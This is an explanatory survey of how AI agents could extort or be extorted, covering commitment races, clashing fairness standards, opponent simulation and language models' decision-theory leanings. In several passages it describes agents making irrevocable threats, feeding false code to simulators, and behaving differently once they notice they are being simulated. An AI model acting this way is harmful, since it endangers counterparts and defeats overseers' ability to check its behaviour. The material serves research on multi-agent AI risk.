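One proposed compromise is for an agent to be updateless about what it observes but to act on whatever it calculates. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that observation and calculation can be sharply separated, and he points out that other agents might not respect the distinction. If an extorter knows that its target acts on its calculations, it can make itself the kind of opponent that the target will calculate it should yield to. A later section covers how the ability to predict can harm an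 agent in this way.

### Whether capability leads to updateless reasoning

One reason to expect capable agents to become updateless is that agents that aren't updateless would want to change themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse blackmail. An agent that understands its own reasoning and can rewrite its software might do this before anyone threatens it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would not want to change back, even after receiving the blackmailer's letter.

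However, a causal agent that rewrites itself is only partly protected, because it sees a benefit in binding itself only where this could cause others to predict something different. Suppose the supplier studied a copy of the target's software last month and has already decided to make a threat. In causal terms, a commitment made today cannot affect that decision, so the target has no reason to cover this supplier in its new policy and would still pay.

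Understanding one's own future choices is not enough either. In what philosophers call "sophisticated choice", an agent predicts what it will later do and makes only plans it will carry out. A sophisticated target knows it would pay the supplier, so it never plans to refuse. Its plans are consistent, but it is just as easy to extort as before.

Casper argues that even a superintelligent system could keep weaknesses of this kind. He calls such a weakness an Achilles heel if designers or training can introduce it, it persists over time, it causes failures in unusual situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. His list of Achilles heels includes updating on the present situation as causal and evidential agents do.

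Another of his examples shows how such a weakness might survive. A predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects an agent to choose and $3 in another, then offers the agent a choice of one box. A causal agent that considers the two boxes equally likely to hold the $3 expects to gain $1, so it plays. The predictor is right and the agent loses $1. The agent calculates the same expected gain for the next round, so it plays again.

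Casper's paper surveys thought experiments rather than testing trained systems, so it shows only that a very capable agent could have such a weakness. The fourth property matters most here. If an agent seldom meets anyone who predicts and threatens it, training does little to remove a tendency to yield. If it meets extorters often, yielding causes losses in ordinary use, and either training or the agent's developers may correct it.

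### The attitudes of language models

Language models provide some evidence on whether decision-theoretic views change with capability. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published test questions, later named DTBench, about situations in which an agent deals with predictors or copies of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. It has 407 capability questions, which test whether a model can reason correctly about such situations, and 130 attitude questions, which test what the model favours.

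The strongest models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 98%, compared with 40% for random guessing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The attitude questions have no objectively correct answers.

Oesterheld and colleagues found in their original study that more capable models leaned more towards evidential decision theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Across all the models the benchmark's makers have since tested, the correlation between scores on the capability questions and rejection of causal answers is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's.

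Stronger models might just be better at applying a preference that weaker models share. To check this, the researchers compared models' attitudes to particular scenarios, controlling for how well each model understood them. General ability still predicted attitude, so better understanding of the scenarios does not explain the whole trend.

The cause is unclear. Some observers suspect developers are training on more text from LessWrong, an internet forum where evidential and updateless views are popular, or that other companies are training their models on Claude's answers. Deference to experts also affects the results. With default wording, Fable 5 takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it takes one when the prompt tells it to disregard what most philosophers think.

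The trend is weak evidence about extortion, because causal and evidential agents both pay the blackmailer. A model could move all the way from causal to evidential reasoning without becoming harder to blackmail, and it would become more likely to pay when sent the termite letter. A move towards updateless reasoning would help, but DTBench barely measures this, since evidential and updateless theories agree on most of its questions. In one analysis, which left out questions that also measured other things, Claude Opus 4.7 departed from the evidential answer on 17 questions, and updateless theories clearly disagreed with ordinary evidential theory on only two of them. DTBench's makers plan to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

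Models give a clearer answer when asked directly. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in 100 out of 100 trials. This shows which theory the models endorse when asked, but not that they would refuse to give in to a threat when refusing could lead to losses.

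Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions, using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Six defected every time at 0% similarity and cooperated every time at 100%, which fits evidential or functional reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Even current models differ widely in how they act on the same information, though this game involves no threats.

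Training can also push a model towards causal reasoning. In the Kimi experiment, researchers placed Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperated got 1 each, and two that defected got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

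If half the answers in a group cooperate, a cooperating answer earns about −0.07 on average and a defecting one about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though each answer would earn 1 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench, 24 of its answers switched from the evidential side to the causal side and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources. They do not know how strong it would be in commercial training, where the pressure may be weaker and other training might cancel it.

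The experiment does show that making a model better at winning against other agents can make it less inclined to use the reasoning that lets copies cooperate. A model might not undo such a change, because it would judge any alternative by the decision theory it already holds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, states in its 2026 research agenda that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. It asks whether the attitudes of early AI systems, and of the people who build them, could therefore shape how later systems bargain.

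## When both sides can bind themselves in advance

A target that can bind itself doesn't have to rely on its reasoning to hold firm. It might rewrite its code so that it cannot pay, or hand its money to a second system with fixed instructions never to give in. An extorter can use the same methods to make sure it carries out its threat. If only one side has bound itself and the other knows this, the bound side gets its way. If both have, the target refuses and the extorter carries out its threat.

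Developers will probably build the ability to make binding commitments into AI systems for ordinary reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a system that is easier to trust with private information because it has committed to erasing that information. But the same ability can mean that nobody can call off a commitment that has turned out badly.

### Why each side wants to commit first

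In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that such races arise among agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it treats a loss arranged by an extorter like one the weather might cause.

Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the target to yield and not to retaliate. It also yields to credible threats itself, because yielding then does it less harm than resisting. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to be first. In daily life, concern for reputation often keeps people from yielding, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks this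 concern may not be enough when a single threat has very high stakes.

An agent counts as first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. If the target binds itself in January, and the supplier binds itself in March without checking whether the target has done so, neither has influenced the other and they will clash.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking for long. Further thought would improve the commitment, but it might also reveal what the other side has committed to, and the agent would then give way. Adopting updateless reasoning raises the same problem, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the risk of committing too soon, but claims that each will still commit earlier than would be best for all of them.

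On this account, knowing more can be a disadvantage. A reader of the post suggested that the race is one of understanding, so the better predictor should win. Kokotajlo replied that an ignorant agent might commit to war unless its opponent accepts a plan that favours the ignorant agent. A better-informed opponent that foresees this and cares only about consequences will accept the plan.

Kokotajlo argues that people cannot bind themselves for life at will, but an AI system might be able to by changing its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. Threats that are damaging to carry out are fairly rare among people, but for these reasons they may not be rare among AI agents. These are predictions about future systems, and he says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

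### Commitments that clash

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each want a larger share of a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but the other needs time to verify that this has happened. Both may lock in the demand during that delay and discover only afterwards that their demands total 120%.

Whether it makes sense for a system to lock in a demand depends on how likely it thinks the other is to have done the same. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither system locks in a demand, they split it evenly. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight and destroy the resource. A system that sees a 10% chance that the other has locked in expects 54 from locking in and 49 from holding back. Locking in is better as long as that chance is below 20%. If both systems put the chance at 10%, both lock in and get nothing.

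Agents can also clash when neither wants more than it thinks is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into war.

The two solutions are standard ways to define a fair bargain. Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 90 hours of computing time, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. A can use all 90 hours, but B can use only 45, and each agent places equal value on every hour it can use.

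| | A's hours | B's hours | Product | Share of each side's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | A 50%, B 100% |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | A 67%, B 67% |

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A claims 60 hours and B claims 45, which together is 15 more than are available. Each sees the other as a bully. If they swap standards, their claims total only 75 hours and don't conflict. Disagreement about fairness is therefore dangerous only when each side holds the standard that favours it. An agent that picks its standard after learning which role it will play may well pick the one that favours it.

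The outcome also depends on how B punishes overclaiming. If B instead followed the graded refusal described earlier, it would accept A's claim to 60 hours with a probability just under 45/60. They would then reach a deal about three times in four, and A would gain nothing by overclaiming.

### Committing to ignore commitments

If a target binds itself to refuse, the supplier could bind itself to cut off anyone who refuses, whatever they have committed to. The target could then bind itself to refuse even suppliers that have done this, the supplier could bind itself to threaten even targets like that, and so on. Writing the commitments as programs does not end the regress, because if each program runs the other to predict its response before giving its own, neither finishes.

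A reader of *The Commitment Races problem* quotes a 1984 passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit describes part of this regress. Two people share an island, and one of them has a bomb that could destroy it. He always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other man work for him. The other man frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. Parfit remarks that the bomb's owner was foolish not to have threatened beforehand to disregard such a change. One day the owner forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one.

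The regress itself doesn't favour the target, because each side can always add another commitment. The payoffs in the running example favour the supplier, which loses only 2 in a clash while the target loses 30. The target also depends more on its commitment being seen. Against a supplier that threatens all other targets, the target gains from binding itself only if the supplier overlooks the commitment less than a third of the time, the same break-even rate as for mistaken threats. The supplier can gain from committing even if it knows nothing about the target's commitment, unless more than five in six targets have bound themselves to refuse, and a single target can do little to bring that about.

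A target might instead try not to hear the threat. Another reader of the post points out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold, so his opponent gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replies that refusing to look is much like a commitment, because the driver has bound himself to act on what he already expects. If both drivers misjudge each other, they can still crash. Likewise, a target that blocks all messages from suppliers has in effect adopted a policy of refusal.

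### Two proposals for avoiding the clash

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, disputes that agents have to hurry. It considers superintelligent agents that learn about each other by simulating each other. Such an agent can take its time deciding what to commit to, provided it does not look at the other side first and finishes before its reasoning takes too much computation for the other to simulate. Both agents know that the other will also commit without looking, so each has a reason to choose a demand compatible with the other's.

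The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each. Destroying the excess leaves each with 49%, which is two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. The process continues until both have 47%.

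Without the extra penalty, an agent could safely demand 70%, hoping to meet one that asks for only 30%. If the gamble failed, it would still get the 49% that a modest demand would have earned. With the penalty, a small overlap between demands still reduces payoffs only slightly, but a large one reduces them sharply. If both agents demanded 60%, each would get 20%, and if both demanded two thirds or more, they would get nothing. The proposal therefore relies on the agents guessing each other's demands fairly well, which superintelligent agents should be able to do, according to the post.

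Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made an unconditional demand before learning of the exception. Doing so improves the agent's results against such opponents and seems not to encourage more of them, since the exception excludes anyone who counted on it. But if many agents reason this way, those that blindly make unconditional demands will win, and the race resumes. The author also became less sure that an agent can plan its commitment without imagining its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by that opponent. The author still thought the penalty rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

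A protocol called Boomerang is meant to slow commitments down instead. It needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent can withdraw it until then. Before the delay ends, the agent submits its final decision in a form nobody else can read, and reveals it afterwards. This decision may depend on another agent's decision only if that agent's delay ended earlier.

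In a game of Chicken with a delay of one minute, suppose Alice commits to driving straight after one second, and Bob, who has not noticed, does the same a second later. They would crash without the protocol, which lets Bob submit a decision to withdraw if Alice does not. Only he can make his decision depend on hers, so Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. A further rule lets them agree on something better. For example, Bob might offer to stop, admit defeat and pay Alice a little if she withdraws too.

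Bob could still refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice will back down. Agents could also avoid the delay by making commitments outside the protocol, or by paying a proxy known to be reliable to submit a decision they have already announced. The protocol depends on making such commitments harder or less credible.

Even if it works, Boomerang does more to prevent clashes than to prevent extortion, because whoever commits second is expected to back down. A supplier that publishes its threat before the target publishes a refusal would collect its 10, while a target that publishes its refusal first would be safe. Both sides would therefore race to commit as soon as the system opens.

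### The motive not to look

Both proposals would be unnecessary if agents could make their commitments conditional. In the 60% example, each system could promise to withdraw its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that a system might decline to make this promise because the other side, seeing that it will withdraw in a clash, has an incentive to demand more.

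Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote both that agenda and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* (2023), regards this as the core of the problem. Conditional commitments and updateless reasoning can prevent foolish commitments that result from overlooking a possibility. If the agents in the computing-time example clashed only because one had never heard of the other's standard of fairness, an exception for such cases would prevent the clash. But each agent still has a motive to limit how far its choices depend on the other's, and if both act on it, they are again playing Chicken.

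In DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them, and Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looks, he is probably doing so to accommodate her demands, so she can choose a program that demands more from anyone who has looked. Bob then has to choose between a safe but worse deal and a risky attempt at a better one.

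Suppose that looking would leave Bob with 30 out of 100. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 when the demands are compatible and nothing when they aren't. He does better on average by not looking if he thinks the demands have more than a 60% chance of being compatible, so he might knowingly accept an almost 40% risk of conflict.

Bob could instead choose his program blindly but have it lower its demands whenever they clash with Alice's. This fails for the same reason. Her program can demand more from any program that lowers its own demands.

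The two might still coordinate if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as determining the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that this holds for all capable agents, since two can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence. Bob's past behaviour may not help much either, because his earlier dealings probably had lower stakes and he will have changed his beliefs about other agents since then.

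DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He worries about agents whose values or beliefs are unusual enough to make an aggressive demand look worth the risk. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which people also showed restraint. Responders in an ultimatum game could commit in advance to rejecting offers, which gave them the same incentives as an ordinary proposer. They did use this power, but they made less aggressive demands than proposers do, and less aggressive ones than theory predicts.

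### Verification and time pressure

The two sides of this debate mean different things by time pressure. The 2025 post is right that a superintelligent agent doesn't need to rush its calculations if it can avoid looking at its opponent. Kokotajlo is concerned with an earlier stage, when AI systems might make binding commitments based on poor reasoning. DiGiovanni adds that agents may want to commit before they are able to.

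DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes an agent that has worked out a sophisticated bargaining policy but cannot yet prove that it will follow that policy. Meanwhile, its opponent might lock in a high demand to influence it. To prevent this, the agent can cut itself off from news of the opponent's commitments until it is ready. The opponent may do the same, and then neither will learn of a clash in time to avoid it.

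All these writers assume that agents can eventually make their commitments believable. The 2025 post relies on accurate simulation, and Boomerang relies on a public record. DiGiovanni's model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, so better verification alone would not remove the danger he describes. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that committing through open code becomes difficult when others cannot inspect all of the code, or when the agent can change it afterward.

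If verification were weaker, targets would doubt more threats and refuse them, so suppliers would find extortion harder. But suppliers would also find it harder to recognise targets that had bound themselves to refuse, and would threaten more of them by mistake.

Some remedies need more verification than a commitment to refuse does. Yudkowsky has suggested that agents with different ideas of fairness settle on a wasteful compromise, much as the players in *Cooperative Oracles* do. Each side keeps making proposals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until the proposals meet.

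*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* describes a friendly AI system offering this procedure to a hostile one. The hostile system declines because it expects the friendly one to back down without the procedure, and suspects it will demand more once the worst conflict is ruled out. The friendly system could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. To make that promise credible, it would have to prove how it would have behaved if it had expected the hostile system to decline, which may be harder to verify than a simple promise to refuse. Safe Pareto improvements, covered in a later section, can have the same problem.

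## How predicting an opponent can help or expose an agent

Opponent modelling means predicting what another agent will do from its code, its record or its behaviour so far. A target can use it to tell real threats from bluffs. Suppose four in ten suppliers who threaten to cut off a service would really do so after a refusal. If the target cannot identify those four, refusing would lose it 12 on average, so it pays 10 every time. If it can, it pays only those four and loses 4 on average.

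That gain may not last. Once suppliers know that targets can recognize bluffs, they have a reason to commit to carrying out their threats, and a target that predicts a threat is certain to be carried out goes back to paying 10 every time. An agent that predicts well and then simply chooses its best response to the prediction can even do worse than an opponent that predicts almost nothing.

### The number game

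*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is an AI agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

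The human doesn't know how the agent's decision theory works, but has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. The human therefore expects that the agent would foresee a 9 and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. So the human writes 9, and the agent writes 1. Nine is the most the human can safely ask for. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose a number that lets the human get paid.

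The human only needs to know that the agent will foresee the choice and adapt to it. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum discussion of the game, one reader notes that the result would be the same if the human showed the agent the number and left the room. Another argues that being predictable works here like a binding commitment, because the agent can no longer expect the human to ask for less.

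The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. The discussion includes a smaller game in which the two numbers can total at most 3, so the choice is between writing 1 and writing 2. Writing 1 earns $1 whatever the predictor expects. Writing 2 earns $2 if the predictor predicts it and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

A supplier could treat a target in the same way. If the supplier knows that the target simulates suppliers and then picks the reply that leaves it with the smallest loss, it can write a short program that cuts off the service unless the target pays, with no exceptions. The target runs the program, sees that it will lose the service if it refuses, and pays. The supplier can demand more than 10, because the target would rather pay 29 than suffer a harm of 30.

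Updateless reasoning was supposed to prevent this, and it does against some extorters. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. If a blackmailer, like the one described earlier, makes a threat only after working out that the agent will pay, the agent can prove that a policy of refusing leads to no threat, so it refuses.

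In the number game, the agent has no such proof. The human relied on a general belief about predictors instead of simulating the agent, so the agent concludes that the human writes 9 and that the most it can get is $1. The same agent defeats a blackmailer who models it closely but gives in to a person who barely models it.

### Deciding before predicting

A related problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program but can correctly predict its choice by reasoning about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program, so it learns whether the closed box holds $1,000,000 before it chooses. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets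 only $1,000. A slower agent that could not simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1,000,000.

The agent in both games is updateless about what it observes but acts on whatever it calculates. One fix is to make it choose a policy before it has calculated too much. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, by the LessWrong writer abramdemski (2017), develops this fix for agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to pick a rule for how to use the better beliefs it will have later. It then runs the inductor for longer and follows the rule.

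In Agent Simulates Predictor, the first stage has to end before the agent can foresee what the predictor will do. If the predictor is strong enough to work out which rule the agent will pick, it fills the box or leaves it empty according to that rule. The agent therefore picks the rule of taking one box and keeps to it after simulating the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

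In the number game, the agent could decide before simulating anyone that it will write 5 whatever it foresees. It could also adapt graded refusal and give way to a predicted 9 less than five times in nine, so that writing 9 earns the human under $5 on average. A human who knew about either rule would do better to write 5, but one who did not know would still write 9. Both players would then get nothing every time under the first rule, and a little over four times in nine under the second. Either rule protects the agent by committing it in advance, which brings back the risk of clashing commitments.

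The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how early the agent should decide. The agent has to wait until its beliefs are good enough to judge policies sensibly, but decide before it foresees what it needs to ignore. Martín Soto, whose doubts about updateless reasoning came up earlier, replied to abramdemski that this problem has no general solution. Greater capability may make the timing harder, since a powerful agent can learn a lot about a simple opponent in its first moments of thought.

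### What simulation does to a game

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give a more general account. They take an ordinary two-player game and add one action for the first player, which is to pay a cost *k*, learn exactly what the second player will do, and make the best reply. If the second player has chosen *b*, simulating earns the first player

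(the most it can get against *b*) − *k*,

and the second player gets whatever that reply gives it. The second player either does not learn whether the other has simulated it or cannot react to this.

The model assumes that an agent that simulates its opponent always makes its best reply, so it never carries out a threat that would hurt itself. This assumption also rules out a target that simulates an extorter, foresees that the threat will be carried out, and refuses anyway. Kovařík and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption limits where their results apply.

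The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it evenly. If Bobble has told the assistant to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Alice expects the assistant to cheat, so she declines and neither side earns anything.

Now Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice simulate it for $7,000. In one stable outcome, she still walks out without simulating it. In the other, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and trusts it without checking the rest of the time. Alice has no reason to change, because avoiding a 7% chance of losing $100,000 is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. Bobble has no reason to change either, because cheating earns $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as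 honesty earns. Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the price of simulating fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. She would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends on what Bobble could gain by cheating, not the price. If the price were high enough, Alice would never simulate, and they would be playing the original game. If somebody paid her to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would effectively move first.

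Being simulated gives Bobble this advantage because Alice must treat its choice as fixed and can only respond to it. Bobble can therefore pick the action that will lead to the response it likes best. In the trust game that action is honesty, so both sides gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes few enough resources, it can make both players better off wherever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. This condition means that both players must do better when that player can commit to a single action than in any stable outcome of the original game.

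In other games the advantage comes at the simulator's expense. Here the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player answers with Down and gets 2. If the row player is sure to simulate, the other player can choose Right, knowing that the reply will be Up. The row player's payoff then drops from 2 to 1, and the other player's rises from 1 to 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and voluntary.

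Simulation can also benefit only the simulator, as in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, or it can harm both sides. In one example, two partners could profit from a joint project, but one could then predict the other's password and steal the money, so the other never agrees to the project.

Applied to the running example, this model gives the odd result that prediction harms whichever side has it. If the target is sure to simulate the supplier, the supplier commits to carrying out its threat and the target pays 10. If the supplier is sure to simulate the target, the target commits to refusing and the supplier makes no threat. This holds only if the simulator is paid to simulate. If simulation is free or costs something, both stable outcomes of the original game remain, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. The result also requires a simulator that always adapts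 to what it sees, and a target with a firm policy of refusing does not adapt.

### Seeing the odds but not the draw

In the 2023 model, the simulator can foresee even random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so the simulator learns only the probability of each action the other player might take. The stakes in its trust game are slightly different, with Alice and Bob each gaining $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and Alice losing $100,000 if it cheats.

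Trusting the robot is worthwhile for Alice if it cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83%. Bob therefore has a reason to lower the robot's cooperation rate to that level, where Alice gains nothing on average. She then can't recover the cost of simulating the robot, so she doesn't simulate it and walks out as before. Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partly, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it cheats. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time for her to trust it fully, and at that rate both can profit.

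Graded refusal relies on the same calculation as Bob's. It works only if the supplier knows the probability that the target will yield but can't foresee the outcome of the random draw. A supplier that could foresee the outcome would threaten only when the target was about to yield, so it would collect 10 each time and never carry out a threat. A target that yields one time in six would lose about 1.7 per supplier on average, while one that always refused would lose nothing.

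A target that uses graded refusal therefore needs randomness that an extorter cannot reproduce, for instance from a physical device. A formula in its own software would be risky if the extorter might have a copy. Always refusing is safer against an extorter that can predict everything.

### The extorter as predictor

An extorter benefits most from knowing who will pay. Suppose ten targets in a hundred would. If a supplier can't tell which ones, threatening everybody would gain it 100 from the ten and lose it 180 on the other ninety, so it threatens nobody. Once it can identify the ten, it threatens only them and gains 100. Better prediction therefore removes the protection that the ninety refusers had unintentionally given the ten.

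Prediction has the opposite effect on refusers. If thirty of a hundred targets would pay, a supplier that cannot tell which ones threatens all hundred and gains 160. A supplier that can tell threatens only the thirty and gains 300. The payers are no worse off, and each of the seventy refusers avoids a harm of 30. A later section covers how the number of carried-out threats changes when predictions are only partly accurate.

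Better modelling also helps an extorter judge how much to demand. Suppose that three targets would pay at most 12, 20 and 29. An extorter that doesn't know which target has which limit does best by demanding 20 from each. It collects 40 and loses 2 when the first target refuses. An extorter that knows each target's limit can demand exactly that amount and collect 61. The limits depend on what each target values and fears losing, so hiding its priorities protects an agent less as extorters get better at working them out.

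Refusers therefore want extorters to be able to predict them, while payers want to stay hard to predict. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example of how being predictable can help. The first player is cautious and picks the branch of the game with the best guaranteed result. The second player truthfully reveals what it would do later, which makes the other branch look safer and raises the second player's payoff from 2 to 3. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) likewise expect an agent that wants others' trust to make itself easier to analyse, perhaps even paying part of the cost. They expect an agent in a purely hostile relationship to obscure its design.

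If most agents that refuse to pay extortionists let others read their code, extortionists would begin to suspect that an agent with hidden code is willing to pay. Secrecy would therefore protect agents willing to pay only as long as many of those that refuse also had reasons to keep their code private, such as trade secrets.

A payer might instead pose as a refuser. The 2023 paper lists several ways a simulation can mislead. The other side may supply false code or change the code after sharing it, and an agent may notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently. Kovařík and his co-authors expect this last problem to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable. Extorters can use the same tricks to make a bluff look like a binding commitment, so gains in prediction may not last if deception also improves.

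Language models already predict their opponents' behaviour, with uneven results. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes negotiating agents that have a second model play the other side. The second model summarises the opponent's behaviour so far and answers as the opponent would. When unsure, it is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent it is helping. An extorter using this method would tend to overestimate how readily targets pay, and would threaten some that refuse. GPT-5.2 also misjudged its opponents in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where it systematically underestimated their aggression.

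A model may also predict an opponent correctly and then fail to use the prediction. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a model called Jev played simple games as if its opponent chose at random, although it could usually predict the opponent's choice when asked separately. In games where treating the opponent as random gives the wrong answer, Jev's accuracy rose from 33% to 94% when a program wrote Jev's own prediction into the description of the game. A model that predicts well in a test therefore may not act on its predictions when it bargains.

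### Weak and strong modelling on each side

The table uses the payoffs of the running example and assumes that extorters drop threats they expect to lose by.

| | Target models weakly | Target models strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter models weakly** | The extorter gains if it rightly believes that more than one target in six pays. If it believes that fewer do, it makes no threats and targets keep what they have. | The extorter gains if it has bound itself and the target adapts to what it foresees. The target gains if the extorter is bluffing, or if it chose to refuse beforehand and the extorter knows this. |
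| **Extorter models strongly** | The extorter gains from any target that pays when threatened. A target that always refuses is safe. | Either side can gain, depending on whose choice the other treats as settled. |

A target can be safe from an extorter that models it well without predicting anything itself. A one-line program that never gives in is enough, if the extorter can read it and believes that nobody will change it. A target that refuses therefore benefits more from the extorter's skill at modelling than from its own, which mainly helps it recognise bluffs and judge how often it can safely yield.

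When both sides model each other well, they have to avoid an endless loop in which each program runs the other. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that usually simulates its opponent but sometimes, say one time in twenty, acts without simulating, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines which outcomes such programs can sustain, including some that ordinary players could not reach, such as cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. The range is still narrower than in endlessly repeated games, where almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than it could secure alone. Mutual simulation does not determine which of the stable outcomes the two sides will reach, including in cases of extortion.

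*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who together watch simulations of their own encounter and can't be sure they aren't in one themselves. This gives a target a reason to refuse, because the real supplier may be watching to see whether threats work. But the supplier has a similar reason to carry out its threat, since the real target may be watching to see whether it can safely refuse.

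If both sides get their modelling skill from the same source, the benefits may cancel out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender and an attacker who each search one of two places for a treasure. If neither knows where it is, each expects half of it. An AI adviser that tells only the defender raises the defender's expected share to three quarters, while one that tells both leaves it at a half. The prize in that game is fixed, but when a threat is carried out, the supplier loses 2 and the target loses 30. Better prediction on both sides could still help them avoid those losses, even if it didn't affect who ends up with the 10.

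## Why agents that learn from their opponents can be extorted

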